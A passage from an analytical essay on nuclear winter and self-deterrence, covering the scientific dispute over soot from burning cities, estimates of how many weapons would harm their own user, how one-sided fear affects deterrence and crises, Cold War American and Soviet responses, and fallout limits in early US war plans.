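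Some critics questioned the honesty of the theory's advocates. George Rathjens of MIT accused them of misrepresenting science to the public, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity," according to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). These complaints concern how Sagan and others presented their results, especially his talk of extinction, and don't settle how cold it would get. Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm about igniting the air, called Sagan a propagandizer but did not deny that the climate might cool. He argued only that nobody could know. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, by Rueter and Kalil, showed that strategists, hawks and doves alike, mostly found in the theory what they already believed.

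The theory's defenders pointed to a three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. *Nuclear Winter*, Malone's letter to a science newspaper, argued too optimistically that the study's publication in 1985 had resolved the scientific issue. The TTAPS scientists later lowered their estimate of the cooling, as Browne (1990) reported in *The New York Times*, but the cooling they predicted was still harmful. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018) cites later three-dimensional simulations in which midsummer temperatures over land in the northern mid-latitudes fell by an average of 10 to 20°C. Sagan had written, citing David Pimentel and Mark Sorrells, that a drop of 12 to 15°C would eliminate American wheat and corn. By 1990, the case that nuclear winter would cause extinction or had a sharp threshold was much weaker, but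 the case that an all-out war would ruin the attacker's harvests was still strong.

### Self-assured destruction

Research almost stopped after the Cold War and picked up again in 2007, when some of the same scientists began to use modern climate models and study smaller wars. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) concluded that a war between the United States and Russia could produce a nuclear winter even after the cuts planned under the New START treaty, and that an attack by either side could therefore be suicidal. They also found that if India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over cities, temperatures could fall below those of the Little Ice Age, the cold centuries before about 1850. Those bombs would have about 0.03 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals.

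Researchers first estimate the soot, usually by assuming that each bomb burns 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima, and estimating the fuel from population density. For the war between India and Pakistan, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, estimated 6.6 million tons of soot and about 44 million casualties. Researchers then put the soot into the upper troposphere of a climate model, which calculates how it rises, spreads and cools the surface.

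*Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) collects the results of the newer climate models. Five million tons of soot, the standard figure for a war between India and Pakistan, cools the world by about 1.25°C within a year, and half a degree of that cooling remains a decade later. Fifty million tons, from about 1,200 weapons, cools it by about 4°C, and 150 million tons, from about 4,000 weapons, by about 8°C. Sagan's threshold was 100 million tons, but in these models a much smaller quantity can do harm for years, mostly because the sun lifts the soot into the stratosphere. Sagan's smoke stayed largely in the lower atmosphere and came down in months.

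In all of these scenarios, both sides fire. One could estimate the blowback from one side's attack by halving the soot. In the largest case, the soot would fall from 150 to 75 million tons, but the cooling would still be between 4 and 8°C, because the first 50 million tons causes about half as much cooling as the full 150 million. So if the soot figures are right, self-assured destruction does not depend on retaliation, but it does depend on where the bombs fall. The high soot figures come from weapons exploding over cities, and a government trying to destroy an enemy's missiles would aim many of its warheads at places with less to burn.

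The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who modeled climate, crops and fisheries after wars that produced between 5 and 150 million tons of soot. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The Taipei Times (2022) cited Alan Robock, a coauthor, as saying that hunger would kill hundreds of millions in most of the scenarios.

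These totals assume that the food trade stops completely and that people adapt very little. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) compares them with work by Morgan Rivers and colleagues, who assumed that trade continued and that countries quickly moved crops and produced unusual foods. In their model, the world could prevent many of the deaths, perhaps all. But Jehn's own research suggests that even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt trade. An attacker that imports much of its food would suffer far more if trade stopped, while one that exports food could keep its harvest for its own people.

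### The dispute over soot

Michael Mills and colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs, starting with 5 million tons of soot already high in the air. They found a cooling of 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C after five. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, used the same 100 bombs and the same climate model, but first simulated the fires and the rising smoke. Only about 0.2 million tons of soot reached the stratosphere. They found small changes in the climate for the first few years and no nuclear winter in any of their simulations.

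Both sides modelled the same war with the same climate model, so nearly all their disagreement is about how to model the fire. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos fire was "not typical" of what would happen in the crowded cities of India and Pakistan. They thought the team had assumed too little fuel and so had missed the firestorms that would carry soot much higher. Reisner's team responded by accusing them of pessimistic assumptions. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code, so nobody else has been able to repeat the calculation. Many of the papers that predict severe effects have a similar weakness, because they come from a small group of researchers and rely on the same simulations.

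Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, tried to settle the matter with their own simulations of the fires and the plume. According to Scouras and colleagues, the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos simulations, but the cooling did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had found. Wagman's team also varied the fuel load to see how it changed the height of the smoke. More fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. A fairly small disagreement over how much there is to burn in Karachi or Mumbai can therefore lead to a very large one over the effect on the climate.

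In *Nuclear Winter*, Bean (2022), a blogger who writes on naval matters, disputed several steps in the 2008 estimate for a war between the major powers. A reader who multiplied his six corrections together found that they reduced the soot by a factor of about 191, from 180 million tons to less than one million, which would cool the world by only 0.2°C. Five of the six corrections are factors of 2.5 or less, so the estimate could be far too high without containing any one enormous mistake. Bean's post deserves much less weight than the laboratory studies.

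### What the National Academies left open

In its defense bill for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the subject. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), set out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The National Academies committee assumed that a country at war would use about half its weapons and keep the rest in case of conflict with another country. It left out radioactive fallout, ran no models of its own and did not say how any of the four scenarios would affect the climate.

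The National Academies judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the choice of targets, the fires, and how ecosystems and people would respond. The committee listed many gaps in knowledge about the fires. Past city fires may be a poor guide because builders now use different materials, and nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings or whether firefighters could do anything useful. The share of black carbon in the smoke is very uncertain, and the committee called the removal of particles by rain a major unknown. Crop and ecosystem models are also limited because researchers built most of them to study gradual warming, not sudden cold.

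The committee pointed out that uncertainty accumulates along the chain and is largest where governments most need answers. It recommended that many teams run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The historian Andrew Ross observed that the committee mostly avoided saying which existing studies were more credible. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) distinguished between university scientists, who generally predict severe effects, and the weapons laboratories, which he thinks benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike available. His suspicion is reasonable, but a laboratory's motive does not show that its calculations are wrong. Wagman's team at Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos did.

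Suppose an attack by the leader whose break-even probability is 10 percent would ruin his country if the university scientists are right about soot and do it no harm if Los Alamos is right. Then he should not attack unless he is more than 90 percent sure that Los Alamos is right. The committee's list of gaps would make it hard to be that sure. Reisner's team also studied 100 small bombs, so even if he trusted their work completely, he would learn little from it about thousands of larger ones.

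He could also wait for better evidence, since the most disputed step is easier to study than a whole nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues suggest surveying the buildings, vegetation and weather of likely targets, partly by satellite, and further research on how city fires become firestorms. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

### How many weapons would ruin their owner

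If the blowback is real, there should be some number of weapons that a country could not use without ruining itself. Pearce and Denkenberger estimate this "pragmatic limit" at 100 weapons for any one country.

They made many assumptions in the attacker's favor, including that every weapon hits its target, there are no accidents, nobody retaliates, and no fallout harms the attacker. They also ignored the extra cancers from a thinner ozone layer. They considered the United States the best placed of all nuclear states because it is rich and has plenty of farmland. They assumed very strict rationing there, with the government giving no food to people who would starve anyway. This leaves the most food for everyone else and so gives a minimum number of deaths. They then drew the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges many times and averaged the results.

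| American weapons exploded abroad | Soot in the stratosphere | Expected American deaths from starvation |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 million tons | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 million tons | 140,000 |
| 100 | 4 million tons | 0 |

Using fewer weapons reduces soot less than proportionally because the first bombs would go to the most crowded cities, which have the most to burn. Pearce and Denkenberger assumed that soot varies with the square root of the number of weapons, so one-seventh of the weapons would still make about 40 percent of the soot.

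These losses are much smaller than the word "suicide" implies. Five million deaths would be about 1.5 percent of the American population, although that average includes some chance of no starvation and some chance of far more. At 100 weapons nobody starves, and the limit is based on other harms. Pearce and Denkenberger expected about 5 percent of Americans to have extreme difficulty getting food, and the country's food bill to rise by more than $12 trillion over a decade. They regarded this as unacceptable and noted that 140,000 deaths would be nearly 50 times the toll of the September 11 attacks. A leader who believed that a first strike would remove a mortal threat might accept such losses. The limit of 100 marks the point at which blowback would seriously harm the United States, and it would take many more weapons to ruin the country.

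Pearce and Denkenberger estimated very high death tolls for six of the other nuclear states if trade and industry collapsed and harvests fell by 10 percent. About 80 percent of Israelis, 70 percent of Chinese and half of Indians and Pakistanis would die. Most of these deaths would come from the collapse of industry. In China, that alone would kill 60 percent of the population, and the smaller harvest would kill another 10 percent. Pearce and Denkenberger justified assuming such a collapse by noting that many countries banned food exports in 2007 and 2008, when the world was short of less than 1 percent of its food. The bans are good evidence that trade would shrink, but weaker evidence that China would run out of tractor fuel and fertilizer.

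On the disputed steps, Pearce and Denkenberger's assumptions were much less favorable to the attacker. They assumed that between 50 and 90 percent of the soot that escaped the early rain would reach the stratosphere, while the Los Alamos team found that only a small fraction would. If Los Alamos is right, the blowback from 100 weapons nearly disappears, and the limit rises by an amount that nobody has calculated. But Pearce and Denkenberger may also have assumed too little soot. They cite an estimate that a single American submarine with 144 warheads could produce 23 million tons, about twice what they assumed for 1,000 weapons. Their range for crop losses is also wide, from 5 to 50 percent for each degree of cooling.

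They also assumed that the attacker targets cities, because they wanted to know how small an arsenal could still deter an enemy. They acknowledged that attacks on nuclear forces would harm the attacker less, since many of those weapons are far from large populations. Their limit therefore applies more to carrying out a threat against cities than to a disarming first strike.

Baum's limit is lower still, at about 50 Hiroshima-size weapons for all countries together. He started from a scenario in which India and Pakistan fight a war with 100 such weapons, which one study estimated would put two billion people at risk of starvation. He then asked how small the world's arsenal would have to be to make a permanent collapse of civilization very unlikely, and answered that "nobody knows." Because a collapse would also prevent future generations from existing, he thought even a small probability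 of it was worth avoiding, so he chose a number he considered cautious rather than deriving one from a model.

Baum's calculation differs from an attacker's because it counts the harm to everyone on Earth and to people not yet born. That harm is so great that only a tiny probability of ruin is tolerable. A government that cared only about its own citizens would accept more weapons, and one that cared only about its leaders would accept still more. Baum did not consider even 50 weapons perfectly safe, because a war fought with them could start a new arms race and then a larger war.

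He gave two reasons for trusting the science. Climate scientists have tested their models heavily in the study of global warming, and volcanoes such as Tambora have cooled the Earth in the past. Both are good reasons to believe that particles in the stratosphere would cool the surface, which few people dispute, but neither helps to show that a burning city would put them there. Still, Baum's limit depends less on the answer to that question than Pearce and Denkenberger's does, because it is based on the worst outcome that scientists cannot exclude. A study that halved the best estimate of soot would hardly change it. Baum said that the limit could rise as research ruled out the worst cases, which would require showing that modern cities cannot produce firestorms on the scale that Robock and Toon expect.

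## When only one side fears the harm

Two governments may read the same studies of soot and disagree about the danger, and the less fearful one can take advantage of the other.

*Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) considers cases where both governments ignore nuclear winter, both fear it, or only one does. Scouras, Ice and Proper wrote it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, to explain why American strategy leaves nuclear winter out. In their analysis, what each government thinks the other believes also matters. The real severity of nuclear winter affects deterrence and crises only through these beliefs, but it matters directly once a war begins.

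### The threat to retaliate

Fear of blowback makes a first strike less tempting, but it also weakens the threat to retaliate, because smoke from the cities set on fire in retaliation would harm the country that retaliated. An attacker who expects the victim to hold back for this reason has less to fear.

The earlier formula can show how the two effects combine. Let r be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim retaliates, and L the cost of that retaliation to the attacker. If blowback comes in addition to the victory, attacking is worth

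W − rL − pD.

Suppose the attacker values victory at 1, and retaliation and nuclear winter at −10 each. The probabilities in the table are only illustrations.

| Who fears nuclear winter | Chance of retaliation (r) | Chance of nuclear winter in the attacker's estimate (p) | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% | 0% | −1 |
| Only the victim | 5% | 0% | +0.5 |
| Only the attacker | 20% | 10% | −2 |
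| Both sides | 5% | 10% | −0.5 |

The attack benefits the attacker only when the victim alone fears the harm. Scouras and colleagues therefore conclude that each side is better off if only its enemy worries about nuclear winter.

When both sides fear nuclear winter, the attack is still deterred here, but less strongly than when neither side does. Deterrence would be stronger with both sides afraid only if the attacker put the chance of nuclear winter above 15 percent, because his expected blowback would then exceed what he gained from facing a weaker threat of retaliation. So nuclear winter does not automatically strengthen deterrence by making war worse, though many people assume it does.

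American intelligence analysts noticed both effects early. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment by three agencies, considered Sagan's idea that an attack above some threshold would destroy the attacker. If such a threshold exists, the analysts wrote, a deterrent that depends on a large retaliatory strike would be "meaningless", and a disarming first strike would be less attractive.

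How far r falls probably depends on the size of the attack. After thousands of explosions over cities, the attacker's own bombs would already have produced most of the smoke, and the victim's leaders might care more about revenge than about harvests they had already lost. If the attack caused only a few explosions, the victim's reply could determine whether a nuclear winter occurs. Fear of blowback should therefore weaken the threat of massive retaliation most when the attack is limited.

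Some officials and strategists doubt that nuclear winter matters, because nuclear war would be horrible enough without it. Scouras and colleagues call this illogical, since it matters greatly whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions. But they concede that if planners on both sides think this way, nuclear winter will not affect deterrence.

### Small wars and crises

A commander who thinks both sides fear nuclear winter may find it easier to use the first few nuclear weapons in a small war. A few weapons fired at troops in open country would raise little smoke, so he has no direct blowback to fear. The chance that the war will grow restrains him, but he may expect the shared fear to stop both sides short of an all-out war.

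Scouras and colleagues raise this as a possibility and give no evidence that any leader has reasoned this way. They still expect shared fear to make all-out war less likely, by an unknown amount. But that depends on how much shared fear raises the chance of small nuclear use and how much it lowers the chance of escalation. Suppose a crisis carries a 1 percent chance of small nuclear use, and half of such uses would grow into all-out war, for a total risk of 0.5 percent. If shared fear tripled the chance of small use but cut the chance of escalation to one in ten, the total risk would fall to 0.3 percent. If it cut the chance of escalation only to one in four, the total risk would rise to 0.75 percent. Leaders who overestimate their enemy's restraint could unknowingly make the second outcome more likely.

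When only one side is afraid, that side will hesitate more at every step, from the first use of a small weapon to each escalation after it. In a crisis, its opponent can use this to win without fighting. In brinkmanship, both sides let the risk of war rise until one gives in. Suppose a war would be ten times as bad as losing the dispute. A leader might then accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent. If he also expects a nuclear winter that would make the war twice as bad, his limit drops to 5 percent. An opponent who doesn't believe in nuclear winter can then push the risk to 7 percent and expect him to back down.

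Scouras and colleagues doubt that nuclear winter has much influence on crises today, because neither side seems to take it seriously. They also find no sign that any nuclear state has changed its war plans to account for it. If both sides are ignoring a real danger, war is somewhat more likely, and far worse if it comes.

### Promises to allies

A threat to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally is harder to believe than a threat to avenge an attack on one's own country. During the Cold War, NATO expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war in Europe, and its policy of flexible response kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. Europeans had long wondered whether an American president would risk Soviet retaliation against a still undamaged United States to defend them. Nuclear winter gave them another reason to wonder, because the smoke could harm the United States even if no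 Soviet missile landed there.

In a January 1985 paper summarized by Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, RAND analyst J. J. Gertler warned of an "unprecedented crisis of confidence within the NATO alliance" if the public came to accept nuclear winter. The Soviet Union might launch a conventional attack, betting that the United States was too afraid of the climate effects to answer with nuclear weapons. If any nuclear weapon could start a global disaster, small battlefield weapons would no longer be a separate category. The CIA analysts likewise thought that belief in a low threshold would damage the credibility of flexible response and make the balance of conventional forces more important.

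Britain and France complicated the argument, because if either country's arsenal could cause a nuclear winter by itself, it was a stronger deterrent than its size implied. The CIA analysts mentioned this as a possible gain for smaller nuclear states. Gertler worried that Europeans might conclude they no longer needed American protection, and that Americans might agree.

Gertler wanted the government to estimate the harm to the United States from each detonation and to settle its policy beforehand, so that uncertainty would not delay a decision in war. He also thought it dangerous for the United States to change its policy alone, so he recommended encouraging the Soviets to take nuclear winter seriously.

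### The official American answer

Congress required the Pentagon to report on nuclear winter by March 1985. In the Pentagon's report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the basic physics but had "very little confidence" that anyone could soon predict the size of the effect. He concluded that American policy on deterrence, arms control and missile defense remained "fundamentally sound".

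Weinberger treated the uncertainty as a reason to leave the plans unchanged. But in an earlier booklet, which the Atomic Archive reproduces, the US arms control agency argued that doubts this large should themselves deter the use of nuclear weapons. It warned that a massive attack might do serious environmental harm to the aggressor's own country.

He had a better argument against relying on Soviet fear. Some people had suggested that the United States could relax because the prospect of climatic catastrophe would stop Soviet leaders from attacking. The Department of Defense replied that it could not know what the Soviets understood about the climate, or how that knowledge would affect them in a crisis. This objection holds even if nuclear winter is real, because self-deterrence depends on what the other side believes. A government that reduces its forces because it expects fear to restrain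 its enemy will be less protected if the enemy isn't afraid.

The Defense Department dealt with American hesitation only indirectly. It argued that weapons causing less unwanted damage made retaliation more credible. It also stressed that the United States did not deliberately target populations, so analysts should not assume that cities would burn. Rueter and Kalil objected in 1991 that the Pentagon's plans still called for attacking cities. They also pointed out that Weinberger's 1990 memoir of his years at the Pentagon never mentions nuclear winter.

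Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, argued over the Pentagon's conclusions before two House subcommittees on 14 March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would have given the study a D, or perhaps a C minus, in his graduate seminar. Perle called Sagan's testimony shallow and demagogic. His main point was that "the best assurance" against nuclear winter was an effective deterrent force. Preventing a war does prevent the smoke, but such a force deters only if an enemy expects the United States to use it, and nuclear winter gives the enemy a reason to expect that it won't.

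Congress was dissatisfied and ordered a second report. President Reagan's science adviser had called the first one "mostly mush", as Malhotra and Jaworek recount, and the new version in March 1986 again stressed the uncertainties and defended existing policy. The same month, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published its own review. A member of the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told the auditors that target planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast. An official in the White House science office expected policy assessments to be another four to six years away.

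That office also complained that the review, by discussing policy at all, gave the theory more validity than it deserved. The General Accounting Office refused to change the review's tone. Its auditors had recommended no policy, and they thought the lack of agreement was a reason for more analysis.

### What Moscow believed

Soviet officials immediately and publicly accepted nuclear winter as certain and severe. The CIA analysts examined the research behind this claim and were unimpressed. A group of about 20 scientists, led by the mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov, had adapted a simplified American climate model to run on slow Soviet computers. They put in the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, while Sagan's group had estimated 100 to 300 million. Their model showed the United States cooling by about 40°C, compared with around 10°C in similar Western models. Soviet scientists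 admitted the errors privately but kept repeating the results in public.

The Soviet government had much to gain if Western governments and voters feared nuclear winter. It was trying to stop the United States from basing new missiles in Europe, and that fear would weaken both public support for the missiles and confidence that Washington would ever fire them. Aleksandrov testified before Congress, and in late 1983 the Soviet news agency TASS cited nuclear winter while condemning the "inhuman aspirations of the US imperialists". Scouras and colleagues regard this as an attempt to create the third case, in which only one side is afraid.

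They think Soviet leaders probably did not share the fear that Moscow was spreading. They find it implausible that a government would so readily accept such uncertain science, and they know of no record that Moscow changed or even questioned its nuclear strategy in response. The CIA analysts added that higher Soviet political authorities had apparently vetoed joint experiments with the Americans. Soviet leaders would have had reason to allow the experiments if they wanted to know how much smoke a burning city makes.

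The other reading rests mainly on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985 and later agreed to large cuts in nuclear weapons. In an interview with Salon (2000), he recalled that Russian and American models had predicted a nuclear winter, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". The most senior Soviet officials had heard of the theory. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research, said that he had briefed the foreign minister, the defense minister and the former chief of the general staff.

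The CIA assessment can't refute Gorbachev, because the analysts finished it three months before he took office and said they didn't know what Soviet leaders privately thought. Scouras and colleagues object that little evidence from the late 1980s connects the Soviet cuts with nuclear winter. Gorbachev also gave his account long afterward, in an interview about the environment, and described his own motives in flattering terms. Even if his memory was accurate, he spoke of honor, morality and harm to all life on Earth, which are moral reasons for disarmament and don't show that he expected a Soviet attack to ruin the Soviet Union.

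The lack of change in Soviet plans is weaker evidence that Soviet leaders doubted nuclear winter than it seems. The CIA analysts expected no change partly because the science was unconvincing, but more because Soviet leaders saw no American response to the theory. A Soviet leader who believed in the danger might still have kept his missiles because the United States had not responded. The United States did not change its plans either, although some of its officials took the theory seriously.

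The analysts suggested that a better test was to watch Soviet food stockpiles. Soviet civil defense planned for about 30 days, when fallout would be worst, but a nuclear winter would require food for about a year. A large increase in stockpiles would therefore be an early sign that the leaders were worried. Unlike a speech, it would be expensive and would not frighten Western voters. The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry, because winds would bring smoke from Europe and America to its territory sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke to the United States, and its crops were probably more vulnerable.

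### Reasons not to know

More information can only help a leader deciding alone, because he can always ignore it. That was the argument for waiting a year to find out whether an attack was safe. But a leader with an enemy may end up worse off for having done the research, if the enemy learns that it frightened him and stops believing his threats.

Scouras and colleagues think this is one of two main reasons the United States ignores nuclear winter, and that officials rarely mention it. The other reason is that no country can prevent a nuclear winter by itself. They add in a note that some government scientists were embarrassed to have missed the effect of smoke, and that their embarrassment turned into resentment and skepticism.

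But the American government had studied the danger. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated in 1983 that a full-scale nuclear war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive posting that Portside (2024) republished. The National Security Archive (2022) also lists a 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing on "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 study by several agencies that projected severe disruption of the food supply. The Pentagon's research budget for the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, but officials kept the results out of war planning.

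Malhotra and Jaworek conclude from declassified documents that some officials at the Pentagon and NATO saw how much the findings could affect nuclear policy, and played them down in public to protect that policy. NATO also stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war. These are signs of deliberate avoidance, though honest doubt about the science also explains part of the record. Avoidance and doubt are hard to tell apart, because an official who dislikes a conclusion can always ask for more proof. The CIA analysts predicted that Soviet leaders would do this if nuclear winter ever threatened their doctrine, by setting a standard of evidence that nobody could meet, and the prediction applies equally well to the Americans.

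The neglect continued after the Cold War. Energy Skeptic quotes a National Academies committee on nuclear risk, which wrote in 2023 that, as far as it knew, the government had not studied the effects of soot extensively. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) found that official interest stayed low even after the newer studies of India and Pakistan.

Ignorance of nuclear winter has limited strategic value. It helps only if the enemy thinks that the other side's leaders are unafraid, and anyone can read the studies. A president may also first learn of nuclear winter from an adviser during a crisis and lose his nerve. If deterrence fails, ignorance does not reduce the smoke, and leaders would be choosing among plans that nobody had checked for harm to their own country.

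### Closing the gap in belief

Joint research could reduce the danger that only one side is afraid. In 1985 Sagan proposed a joint American and Soviet team, but Perle refused because he thought Soviet scientists let politics distort their findings. Yet the Department of Defense had just written that all nuclear powers should come to share the same understanding of the climate effects of nuclear war. The General Accounting Office reported that Congress also favored a joint study, with Britain, France and China joining later.

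Perle had good reason to distrust Soviet conclusions, but a joint study need not rely on trust. Each side could have run the other's model with its own data and then published both results. Soviet scientists had turned down direct comparisons of this kind, so Washington would have lost little by offering them again in public. But a 1984 RAND paper on American and Soviet strategy predicted that further research would confirm some findings and contradict others without settling the issue, and the dispute over soot has so far borne this out. Still, governments that agree on what is uncertain are less likely to misjudge each other's fears than governments that have never compared findings.

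Publishing findings on nuclear winter also helps. In *Long-Term Consequences and Strategic Reasoning*, William Faulkner, a researcher at the University of Sussex, responds to the objection that states are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever acts on nuclear winter alone loses out. He answers that the findings are already public, that every nuclear state can reduce the risk by itself, and that one state can lead by example. His first point is strong, since a government can't hide a fear that any reader of the scientific literature would expect it to have. But publication doesn't ensure that both sides believe the findings, and it carries a risk. The General Accounting Office recorded the worry that if scientists first raised the alarm and later lowered their estimates, nuclear war might look less disastrous than people had thought.

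Mutual limits on weapons would work even if one side never believed in nuclear winter, because a government cannot burn cities with warheads it does not have. Sagan proposed cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size, which would have brought the world's total below his threshold for nuclear winter of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The Pentagon was offering to limit each superpower to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. That would have left the two countries together with at least five times the top of Sagan's range, and the Pentagon did not expect cuts of this kind to make an all-out war much less destructive.

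Deeper cuts need cooperation that is hard to get. Washington refused to make dramatic cuts without similar Soviet steps, while the CIA analysts expected Moscow to wait for a change in American forces. With very small arsenals, a few hidden weapons would matter more, and smaller nuclear states could catch up with the great powers. A promise to spare cities would also reduce the smoke, but Scouras and colleagues point out that nobody could verify it. If the cuts succeeded, leaders could retaliate without ruining their own country, which would make their threats to do so more believable. But they could also strike first without fear of nuclear winter, so peace would depend on each side keeping enough of its few remaining weapons safe from attack.

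## When weapons are made less harmful to their user

A government that fears its own weapons can make them less harmful to itself instead of giving them up. American planners began doing this in the 1950s by trying to reduce fallout, the radioactive dust that falls from the cloud of a nuclear explosion.

### Fallout after Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that was three times as powerful as its designers expected, also showed how far fallout could travel. Within hours, fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and overexposed about 665 people to radiation. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), it also contaminated Japanese fishermen, and the outrage led to pressure for a ban on testing.

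American scientists had little fallout data before Bravo, because most of the fallout from their 1952 test of about 10 megatons came down on open ocean, where nobody could measure it. Bravo's cloud crossed islands, so survey teams could partly reconstruct the pattern. Two months after Bravo, Borg, Gates and colleagues (1954), in *Radioactive Fall-out Hazards from Surface Bursts of Very High Yield Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that a 15-megaton bomb exploded on land would contaminate at least 5,000 square miles so heavily that nearly everyone who stayed in the open would die. In a moderate wind the lethal area would stretch about 180 miles, and 90 percent of it or more could lie beyond the reach of the blast and heat. Predicting where the fallout would land required wind measurements up to about 100,000 feet.

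The simplest way to reduce nearby fallout is to explode the bomb high enough that the fireball doesn't touch the ground. A fireball that does touch the ground sucks up soil, and radioactive material sticks to grains heavy enough to fall within hours. Borg and colleagues expected 20 to 80 percent of a surface burst's radioactivity to come down this way. After an air burst, the particles are so fine that most stay aloft while their radioactivity fades. It drops to a tenth of its one-hour level by seven hours and to a hundredth by two days.

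Smaller bombs also reduce fallout, but only if the total yield falls as well. By the same estimates, a 10-megaton surface burst spreads a lethal dose over about 3,900 square miles and a one-megaton burst over about 470. Ten one-megaton bombs detonated in separate areas would therefore contaminate more land than the single large one.

A country can also protect its people without changing its weapons. Borg and colleagues thought that an ordinary frame house would halve the hazardous area and that a basement would shrink it by a factor of ten or more.

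### The 1961 war plan

The first unified American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), took effect in April 1961. If carried out in full before a Soviet attack, it would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to the National Security Archive. White House scientists and Army and Navy leaders worried that the fallout "can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy." *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) explains that the Army and Navy were thinking of American troops and the people of allied countries near the targets.

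Fallout on one's own troops is blowback in the strict sense, and an alliance could count fallout on its members as blowback too. Deaths in neutral Finland would trouble an American president's conscience or damage his country's reputation, but they would not harm the United States directly. The planners used the same method for all of these places, choosing control points outside the Soviet Union, setting a maximum dose for each and adjusting the plan until the expected dose fell below it.

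Limiting fallout on Helsinki, across a narrow gulf from Soviet Estonia, required the most changes to the plan. Planners replaced some large weapons, each meant to destroy several targets, with smaller ones, and switched some surface bursts to air bursts. In July 1961 the Pentagon asked how much more "clean" weapons would help. These get less of their energy from fission, which produces most of the radioactivity. Booth (1961), in *Estimate of Helsinki Expected Dose Resulting from Clean Weapons*, reported an expected dose in the city of about 91 roentgens under the existing plan. Clean weapons that the United States had tested but not stockpiled would cut it to 23, and "immaculate" ones that it might develop later would cut it to 6.5.

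Borg and colleagues counted 500 roentgens as lethal, so even the existing plan appears to expose Helsinki to less than a lethal dose. But they warned that the weather on the day could easily make their figures ten times too high or too low. In a bad wind, the existing plan might have delivered about 900 roentgens, while the clean weapons would have delivered 230.

Official histories disagree about whether the plan as a whole respected the limits. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) states that it did, because planners had switched many weapons to air bursts. According to Burr, an earlier history from the same command says the radiation would have exceeded the limits. The way planners calculated fallout may explain the difference. They assumed that one weapon would arrive at each target, although they assigned several to many targets, and they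 left out fallout from Soviet weapons. A plan could therefore meet the limits on paper and still cause dangerous fallout in neighboring countries.

*Threat to neutral and allied states from an American nuclear strike* (2018) reproduces a much grimmer account by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war planning at the Pentagon in 1961. He wrote that fallout from surface bursts on Soviet submarine pens would have "virtually exterminated" the Finns, and that up to a hundred million people might have died in countries outside both alliances. The Helsinki study doesn't support this for an average wind, though it allowed for errors large enough to make part of his account possible.

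Defense Secretary McNamara called the expected fallout "fantastic" and asked for options that spared cities. The next version of the plan took effect in August 1962 and offered five options, two of which avoided urban targets. But commanders still had to be 90 percent sure of severely damaging each nuclear site, so they assigned several weapons to each. Burr thinks this requirement may have overridden the fallout limits, which again failed to protect some areas.

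Attacking missile silos instead of cities still produces fallout, because the surest way to destroy a buried silo is to explode a weapon at ground level. Burr (2018), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, quotes the Natural Resources Defense Council's finding that even the most precise attacks on Russian nuclear forces would cause widespread civilian deaths from fallout. The remedies for fallout and for nuclear winter therefore partly conflict, since ground bursts on silos in farmland produce less smoke but more fallout than air bursts over cities.

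### Small warheads and the "self-deterred" president

Accuracy reduces both kinds of harm. A warhead destroys a silo if the blast pressure there is high enough, and the distance at which it produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield. If better guidance halves its miss distance, an eighth of the yield will do the same damage. The warhead may then be small enough to explode above the ground and still destroy the silo.

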